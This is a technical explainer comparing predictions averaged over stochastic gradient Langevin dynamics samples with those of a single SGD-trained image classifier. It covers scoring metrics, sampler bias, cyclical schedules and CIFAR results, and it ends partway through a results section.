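# Averaging over stochastic-gradient Langevin samples compared with a single trained network

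## Point estimates, posterior averages and how predictions are scored

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in an image and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list, such as cat, ship or truck. Those probabilities depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which there may be hundreds of thousands or many millions. Ordinary training settles on a single value for each weight. The Bayesian alternative is to collect many settings of the weights that fit the training data, run each new image through the network with each setting, and average the resulting probabilities. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is minibatch training with Gaussian noise of a set size added at each step, is one of the less computationally demanding ways to collect these settings. Researchers disagree about whether the average predicts better than one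 well-trained network, and about whether any gain justifies the extra computation.

### Training as a search for one setting

Write w for the whole list of weights, and suppose the training set D holds n images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ. A network with weights w gives the correct label of image i the probability p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w). The usual training loss is

L(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

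The sum grows when the network gives correct labels little probability. The term ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers this loss in small steps. Each step takes a small random set of training images, called a minibatch, finds the direction in which the loss on them falls fastest, and moves the weights in that direction. The penalty also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so practitioners call it weight decay.

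The same loss has a Bayesian reading. A prior, p(w), is a probability distribution over weights that the modeller chooses before seeing any data. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w gives to all the training labels together. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to get the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

The posterior energy, U(w), is minus the logarithm of the right-hand side, so low energy means high posterior density. If the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ², then −log p(w) equals ‖w‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and choosing σ² = 1/(nλ) makes U(w) equal to n times L(w), up to a constant. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, use this identity to describe both methods in the same terms. SGD with weight decay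 searches for weights with high posterior density. The weights with the highest density are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, though in practice SGD stops near the minimum of the loss and seldom exactly at it.

A single setting of the weights found this way and used alone is a point estimate. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, argue that finding the MAP point is not Bayesian inference, because the prediction uses only one setting of the weights. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as a very crude approximation to Bayesian inference that replaces the entire posterior with a spike at one point.

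With 50,000 training images and λ = 0.0005, the formula for σ² gives a prior variance of 0.04. Wenzel and colleagues gave their sampler a prior variance of 1, while their separately tuned SGD baseline used a penalty coefficient of 0.002, which corresponds to a variance of 0.01 or less. The two methods therefore differed in the width of the prior as well as in whether they averaged over networks.

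### The posterior average

The Bayesian prediction for a new image x weighs every possible setting by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can evaluate this integral for a neural network. Researchers instead run a sampler, an algorithm whose output visits regions of weight space about as often as their posterior probability warrants, and keep S settings w₁, …, w_S:

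p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, wₛ)

Each sample counts equally, since more probable regions have already contributed more samples. This method, called posterior averaging, marginalisation or Bayesian model averaging, averages the output probabilities. Stochastic weight averaging is a different technique that averages the weights, which yields one new network and therefore another point estimate.

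Wilson and Izmailov observe that the integral nearly matches a point estimate if the posterior is a narrow peak and predictions hardly vary across it. They expect a large difference for modern networks because many weight settings fit the training images about equally well but disagree on new ones. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) adds that under Bayes' rule one setting is assumed correct, and averaging is needed only because limited data cannot identify it. With enough data, the posterior collapses and the average reduces to a single network's prediction. Pooling models because the mixture is richer than any member has a different aim, even if the predictions are computed the same way.

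A posterior sample also usually fits the training data worse than the weights SGD finds. SGD moves towards the minimum of the energy (the negative log posterior), while a sampler spends most of its time where most of the probability lies, which in many dimensions is above the minimum. For a Gaussian posterior over d weights, a typical sample has an energy about d/2 above the minimum. Part of that excess falls on the prior term and doesn't harm the fit, but with d in the millions, the rest can still be large enough to harm it.

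### Why an average can help, and when it need not

Suppose two networks classify the same photograph into one of two classes. One gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and the other gives it 0.3. The standard penalty is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, averaged over test images. For this photograph, the networks' NLLs are 0.105 and 1.204, with a mean of 0.655. If their probabilities are averaged before scoring, the correct class gets 0.6, and the NLL is 0.511.

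The improvement does not depend on the numbers chosen. Because −log p is convex, its value at the average of two points is never above the average of its values at those points. This is Jensen's inequality. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) state that, for any number of networks, the NLL of the averaged prediction is at most the mean NLL of the members, with equality only when all of them give the correct class the same probability.

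But the guarantee only compares the average with its own typical member. In the example, the better network alone scores 0.105 and easily beats the average, though nobody could have known beforehand which network to pick. A separate network, trained carefully by SGD, that gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 scores 0.357 and also beats the average. If sampling produces mediocre networks, their average can be better than every one of them and still worse than the point estimate.

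The two comparisons gave different results for networks for tabular data. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports that deep ensembles, which average the predictions of networks trained independently from different random starts, improved on their average member at every model size, by 1.7 to 3.1 per cent in log-likelihood within the range covered in pretraining. A method that samples weights around a single solution was compared with a stronger baseline, the single network at the mean of those weights. It improved on that network by 0.2 to 2.5 per cent within the pretraining range, with smaller gains for larger networks, but beyond that range no number of samples helped.

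Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, turn the inequality into an exact account:

NLL of the average = mean NLL of the members − Jensen gap

The Jensen gap, 0.144 in the worked case, is zero when all members predict alike and grows as they diverge, so it measures diversity. An average improves if its members get better or disagree more, but changes that improve the members tend to reduce their disagreement, and vice versa. In a study of nearly 600 ensembles, Abe and colleagues trained members jointly with a loss term that rewarded or punished disagreement. Very small networks gained from more disagreement. Large ones, such as ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer image network), got worse, because most of their predictions were already confident and correct, and disagreement can only make such predictions worse. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually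 Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a gap close to zero, and so almost no benefit from averaging, because the members' predictions were practically identical.

These studies used separately or jointly trained networks, not posterior samples, but the score of an average depends on its members in the same way for both. As a posterior narrows, its samples predict better individually but become more alike. Much of the dispute over SGLD is about which breadth gives the best average, and whether Bayes' rule leads to that breadth.

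### The scores

Accuracy is the share of test images for which the class with the highest probability is the correct one. Jensen's inequality does not apply to accuracy, so averaging the networks' predictions can give a lower accuracy than the networks have on average. For example, if three networks give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1, two of them classify the image correctly, but the average probability is 0.4, which gives the wrong class. At 92 per cent accuracy on 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.27 percentage points, so small gaps between methods are doubtful unless they recur over several runs.

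NLL scores the predicted probabilities themselves. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that its expected value is lowest only for the true probabilities. NLL penalises confident errors heavily. An image whose correct class receives a probability of 0.001 contributes 6.9, so one such image in every hundred adds 0.069 to the mean. Some papers report the log-likelihood instead, which is NLL with the sign reversed, so higher is better. NLL can get worse during training while accuracy improves. Guo and colleagues found that the test error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 fell from 29 to 27 per cent while its test NLL rose. Across finished models, NLL and accuracy mostly improve together, with a correlation above 0.86 in the experiments of *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha,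 Molchanov and colleagues, 2020). A better NLL may therefore reflect more accurate classification, better-judged confidence, or both.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the ideal answer, which puts 1 on the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The averaged prediction of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, while the two networks' separate scores average 0.50. The difference, 0.18, equals the variance of their predictions summed over classes. Unlike NLL, the Brier score cannot exceed 2 for any image, so a few badly predicted images cannot dominate the average. Abe and colleagues use this definition, but Ashukha and colleagues also divide by the number of classes, which makes their figures ten times smaller on a ten-class problem.

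A classifier is calibrated if its confidence, the probability it gives the predicted class, matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80 of every 100 images where its confidence is 0.8. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. For example, if 100 test images fall into two bins, the first might hold 60 images with a mean confidence of 0.95, of which the classifier gets 51 right, giving an accuracy of 0.85 and a gap of 0.10. The other 40 images might have a mean confidence of 0.65, with 28 right, giving an accuracy of 0.70 and a gap of 0.05. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

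If all 100 images go into one bin, the ECE drops to 0.04, because overconfidence on the easy images partly cancels underconfidence on the hard ones. The ECE therefore depends on the choice of bins as well as on the classifier. A low ECE also doesn't imply a useful model. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a model that always predicts the same class with confidence 0.1 has an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 10 per cent. Ashukha and colleagues add that ECE is a biased estimate, and that the bias can differ between the models being compared.

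Averaging never raises mean confidence, because the top probability of an average cannot exceed the average of the top probabilities, so it can help when networks are overconfident. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) found test images on which successive posterior samples switched between giving nearly all the probability to the correct class and giving it to a wrong one. They noted that a mixture of such overconfident samples can still be well calibrated. If the samples are already calibrated, though, their average may be underconfident. Temperature scaling also reduces overconfidence, with less computation, by dividing the raw outputs of one trained network by a constant fitted on held-out data.

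### Datasets, training terms and the epoch

Most of the experiments use small images. Krizhevsky, who made the CIFAR datasets with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same size and split but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images.

ImageNet is much larger. The version in general use has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The labels for its 100,000 test images are not public, so researchers usually report results on the validation set, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024).

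CIFAR-10-C tests a network's robustness to corrupted images. It is the CIFAR-10 version of a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced for ImageNet in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. The benchmark uses 15 corruptions from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression), each at five strengths. The protocol discourages training on these corruptions, so that they are new to the network at test time.

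Data augmentation and batch normalisation, both common in modern training, make the posterior harder to define. Data augmentation trains the network on randomly altered copies of the training images. For CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues flip images left to right at random, pad them by four pixels and crop them back to size. The network is then trained on far more than 50,000 distinct inputs, so it is not obvious what n, the number of training examples, should be in the posterior. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using statistics of the current minibatch. This speeds up training but makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the batch, so the likelihood no longer splits into one factor per image. Izmailov and colleagues avoided both problems by leaving out augmentation and using a normalisation layer that treats each image separately. Their accuracies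 are therefore not directly comparable with those of studies that use augmentation and batch normalisation.

Computation is commonly measured in epochs, or passes through the training set. On CIFAR-10 with minibatches of 128 images, an epoch is about 391 steps; an ImageNet epoch covers some 26 times as many images, and larger ones. Wenzel and colleagues trained their single SGD network for 200 epochs, then ran their sampler for 1,500 and kept 27 settings of the weights. Izmailov and colleagues ran SGLD for 10,000 epochs. Their reference method, full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, is a more exact sampler, but it took as much computation as 60 million epochs of SGD, and they offer it only as a way to study the posterior. Epoch counts also leave out the computation needed for prediction, where averaging over 27 settings takes 27 runs of the network for every image.

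### Three views

Izmailov and colleagues, and Sommer and Rügamer (2026) in *Position*, argue that averaging over the posterior as Bayes' rule defines it predicts better than a single trained network. Wenzel and colleagues found that this average does worse than SGD on standard image and text tasks, and does better only when the posterior is sharpened by lowering its temperature well below 1, the value under Bayes' rule. Ashukha and colleagues and Abe and colleagues (2022) give reason to think that any ensemble would provide the same gain, and that a few independently trained networks, or one larger network, can provide it with less computation.

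## How stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics draws weight samples

The Langevin equation determines how much noise SGLD adds at each step. With this noise, the weights are exact posterior samples only if the steps are vanishingly small and the gradients are noiseless. Neural-network training meets neither condition, so the distribution of the samples always differs from the posterior, sometimes by a lot.

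### From the Langevin equation to the update

The Langevin equation describes a point that slides downhill while random kicks push it about:

dw = −∇U(w) dt + √(2T) dB

Here U is the posterior energy, ∇U is its gradient, T is the posterior temperature, and dB is Brownian noise, whose variance over any time interval equals the interval's length. The first term moves the weights towards values that fit the data and the prior, and the second spreads them out. If p is the density of many such points, the first term carries probability downhill at a rate p∇U, and the noise carries it from denser regions to sparser ones at a rate T∇p. The two flows cancel when T∇p = −p∇U, which gives p(w) ∝ exp(−U(w)/T), the posterior when T = 1.

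A computer has to take steps of finite length. Over a step of length α the gradient term moves the weights by −α∇U(w), and the noise term has variance 2αT:

w ← w − α∇U(w) + √(2αT) ξ

where ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian number for each weight. This still needs the gradient over all n training images at every step. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced it with an estimate from a minibatch of b images:

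∇Ũ(w) = −∇log p(w) − (n/b) Σ ∇log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

The sum runs over the minibatch, and the factor n/b scales it up to the size of the full dataset. Without that factor the sampler would behave as though only b images existed, and its posterior would be much too wide. Substituting ∇Ũ for ∇U gives the SGLD update. (Welling and Teh write the step as ε/2 and the noise variance as ε, which is the same thing at T = 1 with ε = 2α.)

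Since U is n times the training loss L, a step of length α on U is an SGD step on L with learning rate αn. At T = 0 no noise is added, and the update is exactly SGD with weight decay. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a learning rate of 0.1 corresponds to α = 0.000002. At T = 1, the noise added to each weight then has a standard deviation of 0.002 per step.

### Shrinking steps, burn-in and thinning

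Older samplers correct for finite steps with a Metropolis–Hastings test, which compares the posterior probabilities of the old and proposed weights, then accepts or rejects the move. Each test requires a pass through the whole dataset, which would lose the advantage of using minibatches. Welling and Teh left the test out because the chance of rejection falls to zero as the step shrinks.

Small steps also reduce the minibatch gradient noise relative to the injected noise. If the minibatch gradient has variance V, one step at T = 1 adds injected noise of variance 2α and minibatch noise of variance α²V. Halving α halves the injected variance and quarters the minibatch variance. Early in a run, when steps are large, minibatch noise dominates and SGLD behaves like SGD. Later, as the steps shrink, the injected noise dominates and the iterates start to behave like posterior samples.

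Welling and Teh therefore require a schedule of steps α₁, α₂, … with two properties:

Σ αₖ = ∞ and Σ αₖ² < ∞

The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the weights can travel any distance from their starting point, and a finite sum of squares, so that the accumulated minibatch noise stays finite. A step proportional to k^(−0.55) satisfies both conditions. *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2014) proves that the samples then converge to the posterior, provided the energy meets certain stability conditions. According to *(Non-) asymptotic properties of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015), the error after K steps shrinks at best like K^(−1/3), so halving it takes at least eight times as many steps, compared with four times as many for an ordinary Monte Carlo average.

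Users discard the early iterates, called the burn-in, because they reflect the starting point and the SGD-like phase. Welling and Teh propose collecting samples only once αV/2, the ratio of the two noise variances, is well below 1 in every direction. They also weight each sample by its step size, because small steps produce nearly identical samples that would otherwise count too heavily. Users usually thin the samples, keeping them only at intervals, because neighbouring iterates add little new information and every stored network adds computation at prediction time. For example, in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025) trained on handwritten digits for 200 epochs, discarded the first 100 and kept one sample per 100 minibatches.

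Neural networks may not meet the stability conditions in the proofs. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, examine deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row. With N matrices, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so for N above 1 its gradient grows faster than linearly far from the origin. They cite an earlier proof that Langevin steps of fixed size diverge under such growth, since a step taken far out overshoots even farther out. They conclude that the existing guarantees of convergence to the whole posterior probably do not cover neural networks. In their experiments, though, samplers of this family recovered correct information about the posterior close to a given solution, in models with up to about 100 million weights.

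### The bias in one dimension

The size of the error is easy to calculate for a single weight whose posterior is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The energy is U(w) = w²/2 and its gradient is w. Suppose the minibatch gradient equals w plus independent noise of mean zero and variance s². One SGLD step at T = 1 multiplies the weight by 1 − α, then adds minibatch noise of variance α²s² and injected noise of variance 2α. If the variance before the step is v, the variance after it is

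(1 − α)²v + α²s² + 2α

The iterates settle at the value of v that a step leaves unchanged:

v = (2 + αs²)/(2 − α)

Paulin and Whalley (2026) obtain the same expression in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*. Dropping the injected noise gives the corresponding result for SGD, αs²/(2 − α).

| Step α | Gradient-noise variance s² | Variance of SGLD iterates (correct value 1) | Variance of SGD iterates |
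|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.58 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 6.32 | 5.26 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.51 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the gradient is exact, and the finite step alone makes the variance 5 per cent too large. The accept-or-reject test, which is left out here, would remove that excess. Minibatch noise causes a far larger error in the third row, where the variance is 6.32. SGD would produce 5.26 of that without any injected noise. An exact sampler would reach 6.32 only at a posterior temperature of 6.32, so in this example minibatch noise has the same effect as heating the posterior.

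Making the step ten times smaller reduces the variance to 1.51 but slows the sampler. Each iterate keeps a fraction 1 − α of the previous one, so it takes roughly 1/α steps to get a nearly independent sample, which here means 100 steps instead of 10.

Welling and Teh's approximations imply that s² is about n/b, the number of minibatches in an epoch, in units where the posterior variance is 1. For CIFAR-10 with minibatches of 128 images, that is 391. Keeping αs² well below 2 then requires a step size well below 0.005, so nearly independent samples are an epoch or more apart. These approximations assume plentiful data and a model that can represent the true data distribution, so the figure is only a rough guide for neural networks.

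Minibatch gradients with the same variance can still bias the sampler by quite different amounts. Paulin and Whalley measure error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance the samples would have to move for their distribution to match the posterior. For energies that curve upwards in every direction, they prove that this distance shrinks in proportion to α if the fourth moment of the gradient noise is finite. With only a finite variance, their bound shrinks like √α. They show that this slower rate is unavoidable in general by constructing noise that is almost always zero but occasionally very large.

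### Constant steps on large datasets

Users seldom shrink the steps to zero, because the sampler would almost stop moving. They commonly set α to a constant divided by n, which amounts to a fixed SGD learning rate. In *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018) analyzed how the sampler behaves with this step size as the dataset grows, for smooth, bowl-shaped energies.

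The posterior narrows as the number of data points n grows, with a variance proportional to 1/n, but the samples from constant-step SGLD do not narrow with it. At each step the injected noise has variance 2α, which falls as 1/n. The minibatch noise has variance α²V, which stays constant because V grows as n² (for a fixed minibatch size) while α² falls as 1/n². With enough data, the injected noise becomes negligible by comparison. Brosse and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein distance between the SGLD and SGD distributions shrinks at the rate 1/√n, whereas in a linear regression with one weight the distance between SGLD and the posterior never falls below a positive constant.

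The experiments agree with the theory. In a simulated logistic regression with two weights, the number of data points n was increased from 100 to 100,000. The distance between the average of the samples and the optimum shrank in proportion to 1/n for full-gradient Langevin dynamics, but levelled off at a fixed value for SGLD and SGD. On real land-cover data, SGLD and SGD had very similar test NLLs for large n, and both did worse than a corrected version of SGLD.

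That corrected version, SGLD with a fixed point, first finds the optimum w* by ordinary training. It then subtracts from each minibatch gradient the same minibatch's gradient at w*. When w is near w*, the two gradients share most of their noise, so the subtraction cancels it. The method suits a posterior with one peak, but a network's posterior has many, and a reference point in one peak does little to reduce the noise for a sampler in another. Brosse and colleagues also consider shrinking the step faster than 1/n or enlarging the minibatch as n grows. Either change, or a suitable mixture, restores accuracy with total computation proportional to n.

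These theorems assume a convex energy, so they do not apply directly to image classifiers, but they do suggest caution about experiments that average over a constant-step run. The averaged networks may be little different from the iterates that plain SGD scatters around its solution. If so, a good score is evidence for averaging but only weak evidence for the Bayes posterior.

The step size is also hard to choose. Users of exact samplers tune it by how often the accept-or-reject test accepts, but SGLD has no such test. Coullon, South and Nemeth (2021), in *Efficient and Generalizable Tuning Strategies for Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, run many combinations of step size and minibatch size for a short time, keep the best third, triple the time for those and repeat. They rank the combinations by the Stein discrepancy, which measures the mismatch between the samples and the posterior using only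 the samples and the gradients of the energy. Because it takes a lot of computation for models with very many weights, they suggest scores such as expected calibration error (ECE) for deep networks. However, choosing the step size by a predictive score favours the sampler that predicts best, which may not be the one closest to the posterior.

### Momentum and preconditioning

SGLD explores by a random walk, which covers ground slowly. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) also gives each weight a momentum m:

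dw = m dt

dm = −∇U(w) dt − γm dt + √(2γT) dB

The gradient changes the momentum, and the momentum moves the weights. The friction γ reduces the momentum, while noise adds momentum back at the rate that keeps the final distribution of the weights proportional to exp(−U/T). Any positive γ gives the same final distribution, but γ affects how quickly the weights reach it.

In finite steps, the Langevin dynamics become SGD with momentum plus noise. Wenzel and colleagues show that SGD with learning rate ℓ and momentum decay β corresponds exactly to a sampler with time step h = √(ℓ/n) and friction γ = (1 − β)√(n/ℓ), where n is the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10 they used ℓ = 0.1 and β = 0.98 with n = 50,000, so h = 0.0014 and γ = 14.1. The product hγ = 0.02 is the share of the momentum lost at each step, so the effect of one gradient lasts for about 50 steps. At T = 0, with a constant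 step and no preconditioning, the algorithm is identical to TensorFlow's momentum SGD.

Minibatch noise disturbs SGHMC as it does SGLD. Some versions compensate by estimating the minibatch noise and injecting that much less. This estimate is hard to get right when the noise differs from one weight to the next.

The weights of one layer may have much larger gradients than those of another, so a step size that suits the first is too small for the second. Preconditioning gives each weight its own scale. In SGLD, the step size becomes αM and the variance of the injected noise becomes 2αM, where M is a matrix of scales. A fixed M does not change the posterior being sampled. If M depends on the weights, the update needs an extra term containing the derivatives of M, which takes a lot of computation. Rajpal and colleagues point out that several popular samplers, which take their scales from the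 running gradient averages of the RMSProp optimiser, omit this term and so target the wrong distribution. In one dimension, such a sampler spends too long wherever its steps are small.

The error is not always severe. RMSProp-style SGLD recovered the shape of the posterior near a solution better than the other four samplers that Hitchcock and Hoogland compared. Wenzel and colleagues avoid most of the problem by giving each layer one scale, estimating it from 32 minibatches with the weights fixed, and keeping it constant for an epoch.

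### The cyclical schedule

Small steps limit the error but tend to confine the sampler to one peak, or mode, of the posterior. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, demonstrated this on a mixture of 25 Gaussian peaks in two dimensions. SGLD chains of 50,000 steps each got stuck in peaks that depended on where they had started. Their remedy is to raise and lower the step repeatedly. In a cycle of J steps, after j of them, the step is

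α = (α₀/2)[1 + cos(πj/J)]

The step size starts at α₀, falls to half of that midway through the cycle and to about 2.5 per cent of α₀ after nine-tenths of it, and approaches zero at the end. The jump back to α₀ at the start of the next cycle can move the weights out of the current mode.

Samples taken during the large steps would be far from the posterior. Zhang and colleagues judge that even a minibatch version of the accept-or-reject test would take too much computation and reject many of the large moves. They instead divide each cycle into two stages. In the exploration stage, T is 0, so the run is plain optimisation and yields no samples. In the sampling stage, T is 1, the steps are small, and the algorithm collects samples until the cycle ends. The run needs no more training than a single chain of the same length, whereas starting a separate chain for each mode multiplies the training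 needed.

Wenzel and colleagues adopted the schedule with 50-epoch cycles. They raised the temperature gradually within each cycle and kept one network at its end, when the step is smallest. They also tested how much the schedule and the preconditioner contribute to accurate simulation. In a correct simulation at temperature T, the momenta have a known Gaussian distribution that does not depend on the energy function, so the average squared momentum in a group of weights, divided by its scale, should be close to T. They call this scaled average the kinetic temperature. A value that is too high indicates that the steps are too large or the minibatches too noisy.

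For a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10 at T = 1, 98.9 per cent of the kinetic temperatures fell inside their 99 per cent intervals when the sampler used both a cyclical schedule and preconditioning. The share was 97.7 per cent with the cyclical schedule alone, 90.5 per cent with preconditioning alone and 67.6 per cent with neither. Test accuracy varied much less, at 88.2, 88.5, 88.0 and 86.9 per cent respectively, so a respectable accuracy is poor evidence of correct sampling. On a network that classifies film reviews, 95.4 per cent of the temperatures were in range with both methods, and at most 76.1 per cent otherwise. This test cannot rule out that the weights remain in one small part of the posterior, because the momenta can have the right distribution even then.

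Every cycle of the cyclical schedule returns to the initial step size α₀, so the squared steps do not have a finite sum. As a result, the bias bound that Zhang and colleagues prove contains a term proportional to α₀ that more computation does not remove. Their proof leaves out the exploration stage. That stage is optimisation, so nothing ensures that the cycles reach different modes in proportion to the modes' posterior probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest weighting the samples from each cycle to allow for this.

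### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Recent work aims to make sampling less sensitive to the step size, or to reduce the harm from minibatch noise, with little extra computation per step. Rajpal and colleagues adapt the step size automatically, using a running average of the squared length of the gradient. Their sampler converts this average into a multiplier on the base step size, shared by all weights and between 0.5 and 2 in their network experiments. The step shrinks where the gradient is large and grows where it is small.

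Adapting the step size changes how often the sampler records each region, because it takes more steps to cross a steep one. Weighting each sample by its step size corrects the imbalance, so a sample taken with a step-size multiplier of 2 counts four times as much as one taken with 0.5. This weighting replaces the computationally demanding derivative term that other adaptive samplers need. The samples still have a bias proportional to the base step size, and minibatch noise affects them as it does in SGLD. In tests on handwritten digits, the method helped with a prior that creates sharp, narrow funnels in the posterior but made no real difference with a Gaussian prior.

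Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, change the form of the move. In their lattice random walk every weight goes up or down by exactly √(2α), and the minibatch gradient only affects the odds. If g is the gradient for that weight, the probability of moving up is

½ − ½√(α/2) g

The average move is then −αg, as in SGLD, but the squared move is always 2α, however noisy g is. In SGLD the average squared move is 2α + α²g², and the second term caused the excess variance in the one-dimensional example. In that example, the lattice walk would settle at a variance of exactly 1 for any s². With many weights, some error from minibatch noise remains because one minibatch can shift the odds for several weights together, but Mensch and colleagues prove that this part of the error is never larger than in SGLD.

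If the gradient is too large, the formula gives a value outside the range 0 to 1, which cannot be a probability. Mensch and colleagues clip the value in that case, and they acknowledge that clipping can introduce a bias. In the one-dimensional example, with α = 0.1 and Gaussian gradient noise, clipping would occur in about one step in six when s² = 10 and about two steps in three when s² = 100. Mensch and colleagues also test a simpler fix, SGLD with each weight's gradient move capped at √(2α), the standard deviation of the injected noise.

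A third approach uses the minibatch noise. Microcanonical Langevin dynamics fixes the length of the momentum, so the gradient and the noise can only change its direction. Noise of any strength then leaves the posterior unchanged, without friction to balance it, as long as the noise is equally strong in all directions. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) therefore rely on the minibatch noise and inject none of their own.

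Real minibatch noise is far stronger in some directions than in others, which provably shifts the final distribution away from the posterior. On a ten-dimensional, funnel-shaped distribution with known moments, the uncorrected sampler had a squared bias of 0.014 when the added noise was equally strong in every direction, compared with 0.141 for SGLD. With correlated noise, its squared bias was 0.453, compared with 0.147 for SGLD. The correction tracks the standard deviation of each weight's gradient and rescales the weights to make the noise roughly even. This cut the squared bias under correlated noise to 0.004. On a second distribution, a curved valley, the corrected sampler did about as well as SGLD under the same kind of noise (0.070 against 0.074). The correction also ignores the derivative term for a changing preconditioner, so it reduces the bias but isn't guaranteed to remove it.

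The fixed-length momentum also helps in choosing the step size. Exact microcanonical dynamics conserve a total energy, which combines the posterior energy with a momentum term, so any change in it during a step measures numerical error. Sommer and colleagues set the step size from the variance of these changes, which they also use to detect steps that are about to become unstable.

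## The case that averaging posterior samples beats one trained network

A biased sampler can still give a useful average, so the case for SGLD rests on experiments that compare its averaged predictions with those of a single SGD network on the same test images. On CIFAR-10, the average made 19 per cent fewer errors than the single network in one study and 36 per cent fewer in another. The figures probably differ in large part because the single networks were not equally good.

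### An early test on handwritten digits

Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Dark Knowledge*, compared the two methods on the MNIST handwritten digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 400 units and about 500,000 weights. Both runs used minibatches of 100 images, the same Gaussian prior and nearly equal step sizes, so the main differences were the injected noise and the averaging. The single SGD network misclassified 1.536 per cent of the test digits, while the average over about 10,000 SGLD samples misclassified 1.271 per cent. The standard errors over ten runs were near 0.012 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) was also almost a third lower with averaging, at 0.0419 compared with 0.0613.

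A much smaller problem, with 20 training points in a plane, also allowed SGLD to be checked against an almost exact posterior average from HMC. The single SGD network predicted one class or the other with near certainty, even far from any training point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between each method's predictions and HMC's, which is zero when the two are identical, was 0.246 for SGD and 0.007 for the average of about 1,000 SGLD samples.

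Korattikara and colleagues did not average the iterates of constant-step SGD as a control, so the MNIST result does not show how much the injected noise contributed.

### Twelve networks from one training run

Zhang and colleagues made the comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. They ran each method three times, with 200 epochs per run. The cyclical samplers used four 50-epoch cycles and kept three networks from each, so the final prediction averaged 12 networks. They injected noise only in the last 10 epochs of each cycle on CIFAR-10 and the last 3 on CIFAR-100.

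Noise early in training slowed the convergence of plain SGLD and SGHMC (SGLD with momentum), so Zhang and colleagues also helped these samplers by switching the noise off for the first 150 epochs. They then ran the samplers with noise for the last 50 epochs and averaged the predictions from 20 samples. The test errors, with standard errors, were as follows.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-100 error (%) |
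|---|---|---|
| SGD | 5.29 ± 0.15 | 23.61 ± 0.09 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.17 ± 0.09 | 22.98 ± 0.27 |
| SGLD | 5.20 ± 0.06 | 23.23 ± 0.01 |
| SGHMC | 4.93 ± 0.10 | 22.60 ± 0.17 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 4.29 ± 0.06 | 20.55 ± 0.06 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 4.27 ± 0.03 | 20.50 ± 0.11 |

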